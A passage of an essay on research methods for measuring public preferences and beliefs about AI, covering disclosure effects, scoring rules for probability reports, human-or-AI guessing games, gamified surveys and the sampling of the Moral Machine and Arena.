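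A blind comparison of the two sets of texts would probably have favoured the AI, and a developer could have wrongly concluded from it that people would rather turn to a chatbot. The ratings have a weakness too, because people already comfortable with AI presumably drew from its deck more often and so supplied more of its ratings.

In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) measured how learning a text's source changed individual readers' opinions of its author. The 261 Japanese participants read a text and rated its supposed author, then rated the author again after learning what share of the text, from 0% to 100%, an AI had written or edited. Many of the readers who were told that a human had written the whole text said they thought more highly of the author as a result.

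Ratings of trustworthiness, caring, competence and likability fell further as AI's share of the writing grew. Trust and caring fell most in personal writing, such as a letter of encouragement to a friend in hospital. One participant said that even a little AI in an apology made them doubt its sincerity. An apology is supposed to show that someone took the trouble to write it, so this doubt isn't a mistake about the quality of the writing.

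Blind choices suit a developer who wants to improve a model's wording, while one who wants to know whether people would use the model for condolence letters needs to name the source. A study can do both by randomly assigning people to see the source or not. The difference between the groups shows how much the source matters. Asking the same people twice, as Nakano and colleagues did, shows whose opinion changed, but some people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, and others may change it because being asked again seems to invite a change.

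### Answering before seeing what others said

Other people's answers can distort a poll even when nobody is trying to conform. In the population described earlier, 24 people in 100 want a warning and 76 don't care. If everyone answers alone, the warning gets 62% of the votes. If the site shows a running tally, the indifferent people might pick whichever option is ahead. The warning would then end up with close to 100% if the first few voters put it ahead and about 24% if they didn't.

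People also follow others even when they can see the right answer for themselves. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines after several actors all gave the same wrong answer, and they went along with the actors about a third of the time. Preferences about AI have no visible right answer, so people may be easier to sway, although an anonymous website exerts less social pressure than a room full of people.

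Two-round panels are meant to let people benefit from each other's arguments without this distortion. AI Delphi is a panel study of requests on which reasonable people disagree, such as a request for promotional material for a disproven cure. In the first round, each panellist answers alone, saying what the AI should do in 15 such cases, on what principle, and what objection they expect. In the second round, they see the answers of the other panellists and three AI models, and decide whether to change their own. The study withholds the models' answers until then so that they can't influence anyone's first position.

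This design is useful because it keeps both sets of answers. The first round shows how much people disagreed before they heard from each other, and comparing it with the second shows who changed their answer. However, people might change their answer because a good argument persuaded them or because they noticed they were in the minority. Showing some panellists only the arguments and others only the totals would help to separate these two causes.

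Osborne and Bailey tested whether order matters by having participants write their own dating advice either before or after reading ChatGPT's. Those who read ChatGPT's advice first rated their own as less authentic (6.18 against 6.45). Those who wrote first rated ChatGPT's advice higher in quality (5.74 against 5.46), but this result was weaker and could be due to chance, since the study compared six ratings.

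In a repeat of the experiment that attributed ChatGPT's advice to a human, the order made no detectable difference. This gives some support for having people answer first when they will also see an AI's answer. But the result is about how people rated their advice, and doesn't show whether ChatGPT's example changed what they wrote.

### After each round or at the end?

The GPT-5 test revealed the models at the end, while Arena reveals them after every vote. A player who has just seen GPT-4o's name beside a cheerful answer full of emojis can recognise its next answer. For someone who hasn't played before, revealing the names only at the end of a 20-round game keeps all 20 choices free of this feedback, instead of just the first.

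Feedback can also make players care about how their choices look. Someone who dislikes a company and learns that they have picked its model three times in a row may start looking for reasons to pick the other model. In a guessing game, players who see the correct answer each time can learn which clues work, so the later rounds partly measure what they have learned during the game.

A reveal can affect responses as early as the next round. In Nakano and colleagues' study of AI disclosure, each participant rated four texts and learned after each one how much of it an AI had written. By the second text, participants knew that a disclosure was coming. They still gave their "before" ratings without knowing the exact share, but they no longer assumed that a human had written everything.

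Revealing the answer immediately also has advantages. Arena has no final round and its users can leave after any vote, so if it waited until the end, many would never learn what they had chosen. Feedback is also useful if the aim is to find out what people prefer once they know the models well.

No known experiment randomises the timing of the reveal for preferences about AI, so the size of these effects is unknown. A site could easily run one by randomly assigning players to see the names after each round or only at the end, and giving both groups the same pairs. The groups' first choices should match on average, and any later difference would be due to the feedback. The closest evidence is an experiment by Chamberlain and colleagues, summarised in *Beauty Is Human*, in which 65 people rated images either before or after judging whether a computer had made them. The order made no difference,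 but participants did not learn the right answers during the experiment.

### Consent and debriefing

A task can hide a fact without deceiving players. In a blind test, they know that the names are missing and that they will see them later. Outside a test, many people want to know the source from the start. In *Signals of Provenance* (2025), most participants who discussed when a video should disclose its use of AI wanted to know before watching, while a few preferred to find out afterwards because an early label might bias them. If a short notice at the start explains what the task hides and when it will appear, people can decide whether to accept the delay.

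Arena voters sometimes learn only a model's codename after voting, because companies can test unreleased models there anonymously. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the company receives the results privately, along with conversation data, and can withdraw the model. Users should know this before they vote, because some may not want to help a particular company for free.

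Label experiments usually go further and tell some participants something false, so those participants need a debriefing. Nahar and colleagues told everyone at the end that humans had written all of the comments with AI assistance. Nakano and colleagues first described their study as a survey about the quality of written messages. After the first ratings, they explained its real purpose and offered full payment to anyone who wanted to leave, and three of the 264 participants left. But the percentages the others then saw were also invented, since an AI had written all of the texts in full.

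Letting people withdraw their answers after the reveal is fair to them, but it can bias the results if those who dislike what they learn are more likely to withdraw. Three withdrawals out of 264 can cause only a tiny bias. The bias could be much larger in a game that tells fans of GPT-4o that they have just voted for GPT-5, so researchers should report how many people withdrew and, if those people agree, which model they had favoured.

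## Can guessing games measure beliefs about AI?

A belief about who wrote a message can be right or wrong, unlike a preference. A researcher can therefore reward correct guesses with points or money, provided the game hides the answer until the player has guessed.

Awarding one point for each correct guess gets players to choose the answer they think more likely, but it doesn't record how sure they are. A player who is 51% sure that an AI wrote a message and one who is 99% sure will both click "AI" and get the same score, even though the first has almost no opinion and the second may be badly mistaken.

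### Scoring a probability

The game can instead ask for a probability and score it with the quadratic scoring rule, which dates from 1950. If *q* is the probability the player gives to "an AI wrote this", the score is

$$S = 1 - (x - q)^2$$

where *x* is 1 if an AI wrote the message and 0 if a person did. Suppose a player is 70% sure that it was an AI. Reporting 70% scores 0.91 if the player is right and 0.51 if not, so the player can expect 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79. Reporting 100% scores 1 or nothing, for an expected 0.70. Reporting 50% scores 0.75 in either case.

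The economist Paul Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, proves that honesty is best for any belief. If the player's true belief is *p*, the expected score is

$$p\,[1 - (1 - q)^2] + (1 - p)\,[1 - q^2]$$

and its slope as *q* changes is 2(*p* − *q*), which is zero only when the player reports *p*. A simpler rule that gives *q* points for "AI" when it was an AI and 1 − *q* when it wasn't would fail. The player who is 70% sure would expect 0.58 for honesty and 0.70 for claiming certainty.

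The quadratic rule has two weaknesses in a game. First, small lies barely lower a player's expected score. The expected loss is the square of the exaggeration, so being off by ten percentage points loses only 0.01. Second, the proof holds only if players want the highest average score, and some will want to top a leaderboard instead. Over ten rounds, an honest player who is always 70% sure can score at most 9.1. A player with the same knowledge who always claims certainty has about a 3% chance of a perfect 10, so in a large crowd the top places would go to players who exaggerated and got lucky.

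### Do people respond as the rule predicts?

When the score is paid in money, cautious people may also move their reports towards 50% to avoid a bad result. Economists therefore often use a binarized version, in which the score is the player's chance of winning a fixed prize. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this version with an $8 prize on questions whose correct answer was known. For example, they told students that a computer had an 8 in 10 chance of selecting a red urn, then asked how likely red was.

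All the students learned that an accurate report gave them the best chance of winning. Those who also saw exactly how each report would change their chances gave a wrong number 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who didn't. Seeing these details also pulled reports towards 50%. When the correct report is 80%, reporting 70% instead lowers the overall chance of winning only from 84% to 83%, but raises it from 36% to 51% if the urn turns out to be blue. Several students said they had stayed at 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning either way.

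This bias can hide differences between groups. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on competition in which men were more confident than women of beating others at a maths task. Without payoff details, men's estimates of their chance of coming first were 15 percentage points higher than those of women who had performed equally well. With the details, the gap was 4 points, which could have been due to chance. A study of whether programmers are more confident than other people about spotting AI could miss a real difference in the same way.

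Agyeah, Samad and Trujano-Ochoa (2025) confirmed the bias in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, but only by reanalysing the original data. New experiments by Healy and Kagel, in *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, were more favourable to the binarized rule. When the correct answer was 60%, 96.6% of individuals reported it correctly under this rule, even when given payoff details. Pairs of participants also discussed their answers by chat, and the transcripts contained little evidence of deliberate misreporting. Most people answered truthfully even under the simpler rule that pays for exaggeration.

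These results are less reassuring about strong beliefs. The easiest questions had answers of 50% and 60%, which leave little room for error towards the middle of the scale, and Danz and colleagues had found more bias at 80% than at 70%. Healy and Kagel also ran an online version of the original task and concluded that the result depends on the interface. Their participants typed a number, while the students in the original study clicked on a slider.

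Paying people for accuracy may not help at all online. In *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026) found that the binarized rule took people more time and effort, and led to larger errors, than stating a probability with no payment for accuracy.

In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, Healy currently recommends using a list of bets. On each row, the participant chooses between $10 if the event happens and a stated chance of $10, which rises from 0% to 100% down the list. Someone who is 70% sure the event will happen should switch to the stated chance at about 70%. The researcher pays out on one row picked at random, so a false switch point can only leave the participant with a bet they like less. Participants just type their probability, and the instructions or a pop-up window explain the bets. Danz and colleagues suggest asking less precise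 questions, such as which outcome is most likely or whether a probability is above some threshold. For a public game about AI, a guess and a choice of three confidence levels would often be enough.

### From "Human or Not?" to GPT-4.5

*Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest human-or-AI game so far, a website where players chatted for two minutes with a stranger or a bot and then guessed which it was. More than 1.5 million people played in the first month. They guessed correctly in 68% of all games, 73% of those with human partners and 60% of those with bots.

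The three percentages imply that roughly six games in ten had a human partner, so a player who always answered "human" would have been right about 60% of the time, not far below the overall 68%. A better measure of skill is the difference between how often players answered "human" for human partners (73%) and for bots (40%), which is 33 points. A player who always answered "human" would identify every human correctly but have a difference of zero.

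To make the bots hard to spot, the game's designers gave them life stories, local news, slang and spelling mistakes, and had some leave the chat when offended. Players who relied on typos did worse than average, identifying bots only 54.7% of the time in 26,000 chats with a comment about spelling. Many human players also pretended to be bots for fun, so some of the 27% who were mistaken for bots had intended this. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) notes that several features of the design may limit how far the results generalise.

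An experiment can give human partners a reason to be honest. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) describes an enhanced test in which the player chats with a person and an AI in separate windows. Both the player and the person get a bonus if the player identifies which is which.

The results from 2023 and 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), 500 people took part in five-minute conversations, and players judged GPT-4 human 54% of the time. That rate alone doesn't prove they were guessing, because a player talking to a single partner may be trusting or suspicious in general. To find out whether players could tell the difference, we need to compare it with how often they judged real people human.

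*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) avoided this problem by having each player chat with a person and an AI at the same time and choose the human. Because exactly one of the two must be a bot, general suspicion of bots doesn't affect the result. The 284 participants were psychology students and online workers, and the analysis covered 1,023 games. Players chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was instructed to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With basic instructions to pass as human, the figure was 36%. For ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, it was 23%.

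Players chose the AI as the human 73% of the time, whereas random guessing would give 50%, so they noticed a difference between the two but drew the wrong conclusion from it. One player was 87% confident about a partner with "human vibes" that was GPT-4.5. If that figure was the player's estimate of being right, the quadratic rule would have scored it 0.24, compared with 0.75 for an estimate of 50%.

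The game therefore also shows what people think humans and machines sound like. Players most often cited writing style or the flow of the conversation to explain their verdicts. Their verdicts were more accurate when they cited how directly their partner handled questions, or that their partner didn't know something an AI would know.

Some quizzes ask people to judge finished material instead of holding a conversation. The picture quiz described earlier, in which favourite pictures were more often judged human-made, is one example. The speech game in *Human or machine?* (not the translation study of the same name) plays five recorded dialogues per round and asks whether the second speaker is human. Listeners can't test a suspicion by saying something odd, which was among the most effective strategies in Jones and Bergen's games.

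### The latest figure and what people preferred

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues reported a much higher detection rate for written answers in *Too Good to Be Real?* (September 2026). They paired 134 AI answers with real answers to the same questions from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. One hundred people at a university saw each pair without labels and chose the answer that looked more like a real user's. In 93.3% of pairs, the majority chose the real one.

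We can't use the majority's 93% accuracy to work out how often a typical person would be right. If each of 100 annotators had only a 60% chance of being right about each pair, and they made independent mistakes, the majority would still be right about roughly 97% of pairs. Real annotators often make the same mistakes, so individual accuracy could have been much higher than 60%.

| Source | What people judged | How often they took the AI for the human |
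|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, 2023 | One partner, two-minute chat | 40% |
| *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, 2024 | One partner, five-minute chat | 54% |
| Jones and Bergen, 2025 | A person and GPT-4.5 playing a character, five-minute chats | 73% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | A real and an AI answer side by side | 6.7% of pairs, by majority |

The last row doesn't show that people have become better at spotting AI, because each detection rate applies only to one model, with one set of instructions, in one kind of task. GPT-4.5 was instructed to pass as a particular kind of person, while the AI answers in the 2026 study were written to get votes on a website. GPT-4.5 is also much less capable than the models available in late 2026, which might do better in live chat with similar instructions.

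Zhang and colleagues also asked which answer people would rather like or endorse. The majority preferred the AI answer in 60.4% of pairs. Based on their figures, in 74 of the 134 pairs the majority thought the real answer looked more human but preferred the AI's. Assuming that people dislike answers that sound like a machine would therefore have given the wrong result for most pairs.

When the researchers edited AI answers to remove laboured explanations, people found them more human-like in 31.1% of pairs, up 24 points, and preferred them in 67.4%, up only 7 points. The rise in preference could be due to chance.

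The questions about authorship and preference were on the same page, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that answering one may have influenced the answer to the other. Someone who has just marked an answer as human might endorse it to be consistent, or might think the second question calls for a different answer. Asking a random half of the annotators only about authorship and the other half only about preference would remove this problem. The human answers may also have been easy to improve on, since the researchers' collection included unpopular ones. The study is good evidence that people do not always prefer the answer they believe is human, but weaker evidence that they generally prefer answers by AI.

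### Predicting what a model will do

Recognising an AI's writing is different from knowing what the AI can do. Surveys usually study beliefs about AI's abilities by asking people to rate general statements, such as "AI is good at mathematics", from 1 to 7. A researcher can't mark a 5 as right or wrong, because one person may be thinking of school arithmetic and another of research mathematics.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed people what a model had got right or wrong and asked which other questions it would answer correctly. Asking about particular questions made such beliefs checkable. The researchers collected 19,000 judgments across 79 tasks. People generalised in consistent ways, and software could learn to predict their judgments.

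Those judgments often didn't match how the models performed, and more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, especially when mistakes had serious consequences. In an invented example, model A answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and this record impresses people, so they trust it with 80, of which it gets 8 wrong. Model B answers only 70 correctly, but people can tell where it is weak, so they trust it with 50, of which it gets 2 wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 1, A scores 64 and B scores 46. If a mistake loses 10 points instead, A scores −8 and B scores 28.

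The models in that study are now old, and newer ones fail on different tasks. People's expectations may have changed too, so researchers have to measure the size of the mismatch again for each generation of models. The method still works because the new model's answers can replace the old ones.

The same kind of game could cover behaviour as well as ability. A player reads the request for a five-day fasting plan and predicts whether a particular assistant will write the plan, warn first or refuse. The researcher then sends the request to the assistant. Since the assistant may respond differently each time, the player should give a probability. *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* recommends asking about one random case instead of a share of cases, because a belief about a share is a set of beliefs, one about each possible share. The researcher would therefore ask for the chance that the assistant will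 refuse the next time, not how often it would refuse in 100 attempts.

A player's prediction doesn't show what they want the assistant to do. Someone can correctly predict a refusal and be annoyed by it. If a game is used to collect both predictions and preferences, collecting them from separate groups or on separate pages would reduce the risk of the priming that Zhang and colleagues describe.

### Detection skill and general beliefs

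Jones and Bergen's exit survey gives little support for treating a high score in a human-or-AI game as a sign that someone understands AI. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots was consistently related to accuracy. People's ratings of how intelligent AI is were related to accuracy among online workers but not students. Students had some idea of how well they had done, while online workers' estimates of their own accuracy were unrelated to their results.

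Each person played only four games as questioner, so their scores were very noisy and any real relationship would be harder to detect. Still, asking people whether they can spot AI is a poor substitute for testing them.

The game is just as poor a substitute for a survey about AI in general. Someone who thinks chatbots are unintelligent can still be fooled by a bot that uses slang, and someone who expects AI to transform the economy may recognise a bot at once. Opinions about whether AI will do more good than harm involve values and distant events, which a score for spotting bots doesn't measure. A direct question is the obvious place to start with such opinions, even though the researcher can't mark the answers right or wrong.

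### Beliefs nobody can check

Some questions about AI have no agreed answer. Nobody can currently establish whether a chatbot is conscious, so the quadratic rule can't score a person who puts the chance at 20%.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, scores such answers against what other people say. Each person answers the question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of respondents say that a chatbot is conscious, but the average prediction is 20%. Each "yes" then scores the natural logarithm of 30/20, or 0.41, and each "no" scores the logarithm of 70/80, or −0.13. People also get a score for the accuracy of their predictions.

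The argument for honesty relies on people's own opinions influencing their estimates of other people's. Someone who believes the chatbot is conscious tends to expect more believers than a sceptic does. The believer should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than people predict on average, and the sceptic should expect the same of "no". Under Prelec's assumptions, which include a large group whose members draw similar conclusions from similar opinions, honesty gives the best expected score if everyone else is honest too.

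The method is designed to reward sincerity rather than accuracy, so in the example the scores would be the same whether or not the chatbot was conscious. A later proposal by Prelec and colleagues treats the surprisingly common answer as probably correct. This can work for a question such as which city is a state capital, where people who know the answer also expect others to get it wrong. Believers in chatbot consciousness may likewise expect to be in the minority, but nobody has shown that they know something the sceptics don't.

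Few respondents could work out why this scoring rewards honesty, so a researcher would mostly have to ask them to trust that it does. The scoring might help when people hide a belief because it sounds foolish, but not when they have never formed one. Danz and colleagues question whether people have exact probabilities in mind even for ordinary events, and a person asked for the chance that a chatbot is conscious may make up a number. A "don't know" option and a few broad answers, from "almost certainly not" to "almost certainly", would be less precise but probably closer to what people believe.

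## Do game elements change who answers and what they say?

A guessing game can award points for correct answers. Preference questions have no correct answer, so a preference game has to award points for something else, such as finishing, answering quickly or agreeing with other players. All of these give people reasons for choosing an answer that are unrelated to what they want.

Researchers can isolate the effect of game elements by asking the same questions with and without them. The Moral Machine dispute doesn't provide that comparison, because the game and the survey used different questions. Survey researchers have run cleaner comparisons, mostly on subjects other than AI. Many of these studies measure whether people enjoy and finish a task, but far fewer measure whether the game elements change their answers.

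### Enjoyment and dropout

*A Review of Issues in Gamified Surveys* (Keusch and Zhang, 2017) covers the early experiments. In some surveys, the questions were only reworded to sound more like a game, while in others the respondent's avatar (their on-screen character) travelled through a fantasy land. Most studies found that stories, badges and challenges made surveys more fun or interesting. It was less clear whether these elements affected how many people finished, how carefully they answered or what they answered.

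In *All fun and games?*, Downes-Le Guin, Mechling and Ruyle (2011) randomly gave people one of four versions of the same questionnaire: plain text, decorative visuals, functional visuals or a game. According to Research Live's *The rules of the game*, people enjoyed the game and the functional visuals more, although both took longer. The game didn't reduce satisficing, or getting through a survey with as little attention as possible.

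Game elements may also have led more people to drop out. *Gamified online surveys* (Aubert, Scheidegger and Schmid, 2023) cites an article by some of the same researchers in which 72% of people completed the gamified survey, compared with 93% for the other versions.

Aubert and colleagues then tested a much more elaborate game. Their 785 respondents in German-speaking Switzerland spent 45 to 60 minutes weighing ten objectives for managing wastewater. Some took a plain survey, while others played a candidate for mayor of a fictional town, who had to explain their priorities to a journalist and defend them to ten citizens in a bar. About half in each format also received a consistency check, which measured their priorities in two ways and asked them to resolve any conflict.

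The table gives the share of people who started but either dropped out or were removed for careless answers.

| | Plain survey | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Without the consistency check | 52.9% | 66.7% |
| With the consistency check | 64.3% | 79.2% |

The dropout rate was 14 to 15 percentage points higher for the game than for the plain survey. Part of the difference came from a server crash while people were playing. The researchers ran the plain survey in spring 2021 and the game that autumn, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways. But the format itself put some people off. Some wrote that having to choose an avatar and a name seemed "unsafe and not serious".

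Those who stayed found the game only slightly more playful and sociable. They don't seem to have answered more carefully either. The researchers removed 12.3% of those who finished the game and 9.6% of those who finished the plain survey for rushing or repeating the same rating, a difference that could be due to chance.

Lighter game elements seem to do less harm. The student thesis *Game On* (2025) compared a plain survey with one that had a storyline, rewards, feedback and progress bars. Its 203 participants were about equally likely to finish either version, but those who took the gamified one spent longer and wrote more words per question. The extra words suggest more effort, though some of the added time may have gone to reading the story.

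Suleymanov and Lebedev (2024) added emojis to rating scales and put motivating memes between blocks of questions. In their laboratory experiment with 128 students, the additions increased attention but made no difference to data quality.

### Do people give different answers?

People can enjoy a game and still give answers that misrepresent what they want. Aubert and colleagues' five research questions did not cover whether people who played the mayor set different priorities from people who took the plain survey. A difference would not have been easy to interpret anyway, because the researchers had simplified some of the questions to fit the story.

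The best evidence that rewards can make answers worse comes from *Real-time incentivizing survey completion with game-based rewards in experience sampling research* (Dejonckheere, Verdonck and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 193 participants repeatedly rated how they felt in daily life. A randomly chosen group earned virtual coins for each completed survey and could spend them on fun facts or personalised graphs. The coins made their answers slightly less reliable.

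They also raised response rates, but only among people who often bought rewards. Even this may overstate the benefit, because people earned coins by completing surveys, so those who would have answered often anyway could also buy more rewards.

*Effects of gamification on participation and data quality* compared three gamified versions of a market research survey with the industry's standard version, using more than 600 participants. It describes cases where game elements compromised the answers, and design changes that fixed the problem while keeping people motivated.

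*From Players to Participants* (2026) argues that games improve data by keeping people attentive during dull tasks. It cites a study in which gamifying a task raised agreement between raters from poor to moderate. It also cites the Great Brain Experiment, in which 20,800 users played short psychological games outside the laboratory, with results similar to those of a laboratory study.

This evidence is strongest for tasks that measure memory, attention or other abilities, where bored participants perform below their ability. But people can disagree about preferences without anyone being wrong. A game that rewarded players for matching the majority would increase agreement only because players would guess what others would say.

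The closest test on a moral subject is *Testing Design Bioethics Methods* (Lyreskog, Pavarini and colleagues, 2022), which asked British teenagers about technology that predicts mental health problems from a person's online activity. One group played a game in which they followed a story and made decisions, such as whether to tell their parents about a worrying prediction. Another group answered equivalent questions in the same order, as short written scenarios in an ordinary survey.

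Players enjoyed the task more, felt more immersed and lost track of time more often. The two groups gave similar ratings for how well their answers reflected their values and what they would really do. Lyreskog and colleagues take this as a sign that players answered as themselves instead of playing a character. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, since it relies on teenagers' own judgement of their authenticity. The researchers didn't compare the two groups' choices.

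Dropout may also have biased the comparison of enjoyment. Of the 554 people who began, only 301 were in the final sample, 103 in the game group and 198 in the survey group. The game opened in a new browser tab, and many players never returned to the original tab to finish the study. If bored players were more likely to drop out, the game would look more enjoyable than it was.

Kemper's *Enhancing Realism in Survey Experiments* describes a design that randomly assigns 400 people to a role-playing video game or a written version of the same story. It also randomises whether the story includes the hardships of long-term unemployment, to test whether those hardships change people's answers more in the game than in the text. A larger change in the game would show that the game is a stronger experience, but not which format's answers are closer to what people thought beforehand.

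### Preferences as a by-product of play

Some games infer players' preferences from how they play instead of asking for them directly. *A Game with a Purpose for Recommender Systems* (Smyth, Rafter and Banks, 2015) describes a game designed to collect players' tastes in this way for use by a recommender system (software that suggests things such as films). A "game with a purpose" is one whose moves produce useful data. Smyth and colleagues tested the data's value for recommendations in a small trial with live users.

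When researchers infer preferences from moves in a game, players don't have to describe their taste or sit through a survey. But a move can also reflect skill or strategy, so researchers need some way to check the inferred preferences, such as testing whether players like recommendations based on them.

Researchers at the University of Southampton applied a similar idea to ethics. In the game presented by Deshmukh, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Serious Games for Ethical Preference Elicitation*, the player flies a drone that puts out fires in a city. A "serious" game is one designed for some purpose besides fun, in this case to infer how the player would want an autonomous drone to behave. It has three kinds of dilemma:

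- Two buildings are on fire, one with many people inside and one with few. The game treats this as a test of utilitarianism, the view that the best action does the most good overall.
- People need rescuing from a place that could destroy the drone, such as a fireworks store. This tests the virtue of bravery.
- The fire is in a restricted area, such as an airport. This tests deontology, an approach to ethics based on rules and duties.

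At the end, the game shows players how closely their choices matched each theory. Deshmukh and colleagues presented it as a demonstration and reported no sample of players. They planned to test it with users and compare it with questionnaires. Citizen-Centric AI Systems' project page, *Ethical Alignment of AI Systems* (2025), links to a playable version.

The labels would be hard to justify even with thousands of players, because someone who enters the restricted airport may care more about lives than rules, or may believe that a duty to rescue overrides the restriction. A better test would vary how many people are trapped there. A player who enters for ten people but not for one is weighing the rule against lives, while one who never enters treats the rule as absolute.

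### A role-playing session as data

De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025), in *An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play*, recruited only ten players, five men and five women aged 21 to 66. They played a tabletop game about digital privacy, split into two groups. In one scene, an official-looking body invited them to enter a prize draw. They could ignore it, give a secondary email address or hand over all their details. A researcher ran the game, and players kept a diary of their decisions, feelings and disagreements. Afterwards, they discussed how the scenes compared with their own lives.

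De Ninno and colleagues gave these records to GPT-4o, which wrote a profile of each player. A few days later, the players answered ten new yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a code outside a bar to get a discount. The model tried to predict their answers from the profiles.

The model predicted 80% of the answers correctly when given the full records and background material on anthropology, and 70% when given the full records without that material. The researchers also reduced each player's decisions in the game to a list of yes-or-no answers. From that list, the model with the anthropological material predicted 63% of the answers correctly, and an ordinary version of GPT predicted 41%.

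The result suggests that details about people help a model predict their answers, but not that role-play is a good way to collect those details. The full records included players' accounts of their online habits and past experiences, which an interviewer could have obtained without a game. The researchers used the questionnaire only to test the model's predictions. To compare methods, they would also have needed predictions based on an ordinary interview or survey of similar length.

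The accuracy figures are also hard to judge without a simple baseline. If most people give the cautious answer to most privacy questions, a model that always predicted caution might do well without any information about the player. The 41% is a poor benchmark because a coin flip would get 50%. The model also had only 100 answers to predict, from ten people, half of whom had taken part in an earlier role-playing study.

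The game may also have changed the preferences it was supposed to reveal. One player had regularly used university Wi-Fi without concern and learned about the risks during the session. Another was anxious and often went along with the group. The later questions therefore measured what people thought after a lesson on privacy and a long discussion. Asking similar questions before the game would have shown how much their views changed.

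### What else might a player be doing?

A player can make a choice for reasons that wouldn't arise in a plain questionnaire, most obviously because they are playing a character. Aubert and colleagues' respondents played candidates for mayor, so they had a reason to consider what voters wanted. In De Ninno and colleagues' game, players created characters to identify with, while Lyreskog and colleagues avoided avatars and told players to play as themselves. Roles matter for questions about AI behaviour too. The same person may sincerely want the fasting plan when playing the user and a refusal when playing the company's safety manager, because they are answering a different question in each role.

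*Seeking a score* is a danger whenever some answers earn more than others. In the Swiss game, the townspeople expected candidates to take a consistent position on wastewater, so players might have hidden a real conflict between their priorities, even though everyone who finished became mayor. Points that don't depend on the answers are safer, but they can still attract people who care more about the reward than the questions, and points for finishing encourage players to answer quickly.

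Showing players a summary at the end can tempt them to *seek a flattering profile*. A drone pilot who knows that the game measures bravery may fly into the fireworks store to look brave. For the Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues partly checked for this by analysing only first sessions, which players completed before seeing their own summary. The effects had the same direction and order as in the full data, so seeing their own summary can't explain the main results. Some newcomers, though, may have seen a friend's result and known to expect a summary.

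Players may also *explore for fun*, for example by letting the car hit the executives this time to see how the summary changes. If exploration is random, it weakens the measured preference. If players would choose the warning-first plan 80% of the time when answering sincerely, but pick at random in a fifth of rounds, they will choose it 74% of the time overall. Exploration distorts the results more if players are drawn to the most shocking option, because the errors then all go in the same direction. Analysing only first plays also helps here, as does a separate mode for trying things out.

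The effect of *time pressure* depends on the decision. De Ninno and colleagues mention time limits as one way to make moral choices in games feel more serious, and a limit is realistic for a rescue pilot, who would have to hurry. But someone reading two long chatbot answers usually has no deadline, and a countdown could lead them to choose the shorter answer, or the one with a conspicuous warning at the top, because they had no time to read the rest.

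Most of the studies here added several game elements at once, so they can't show which one caused an effect. A chatbot study could test each element separately. Everyone would compare the same pairs of responses, but people would be randomly assigned to a plain version or one with points, a story, a countdown or the promise of a profile. If people chose the response with a warning 62% of the time in the plain version and 75% when promised a profile, the promise would have changed their answers. The researcher would still need other evidence to decide which figure is closer to what people want.

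### Who played the Moral Machine?

Game elements also affect who takes part. Anyone could play the Moral Machine, and many people presumably found it because a friend had shared a result. Rahwan (2018), in *Reporting Summary*, gives demographics for about 586,000 of the 2.3 million players, and only 27% of this smaller group were women. Awad and colleagues report that most were men, had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. These figures come from an optional survey that the site added four months after its launch, so they cover only people who chose both to play and to answer the survey.

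Reweighting can correct for some of this imbalance. Suppose 27% of players are women and 73% are men, and that 70% of the women and 50% of the men choose the warning-first plan. The raw result is 55%. If the population is half women, each woman should count about 1.85 times and each man about 0.68 times, which raises the result to 60%. The weighted result is less precise because it depends more on the smaller group. With these weights, 1,000 players provide about as much information as 790 would without them.

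Awad and colleagues matched American players to the US population by age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference between pedestrians and passengers. One reason is that different groups of players mostly had preferences in the same direction. For example, both men and women tended to save women, though the tendency was stronger among women.

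But reweighting assumes that the women who played resemble the women who didn't. If people who hate the idea of ranking lives closed the page, they are missing from every age group and income bracket, and no weighting can correct for their absence. The same is true of people who dislike games. Aubert and colleagues' final sample had a similar age and gender mix in all four groups, but it may still have consisted mainly of people willing to tolerate avatars.

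Awad and colleagues also found that countries culturally further from the United States tended to differ more from it in their moral preferences, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that the answers contain real information about the countries. It doesn't show that the country averages are right, because the same kind of person may have been missing from every country's sample.

Having more players doesn't solve this problem either. DilemmaDash, a newer game that gives people and AI systems the same moral dilemmas, asks players to share it with people who think differently from them. This may bring in a wider range of players, but players decide whom to invite, and the people they invite decide whether to play. If a game records only choices and nothing about the players, researchers can't even correct for age or gender.

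### How far can organised votes move a ranking?

Public sites that rank AI models also depend on volunteers. Arena's visitors choose whether and how often to vote, and which prompts to use. If programmers vote more than other people, the ranking reflects both their tastes and their coding questions. Reweighting the votes by age would do little to correct this, because two people of the same age may bring different tasks.

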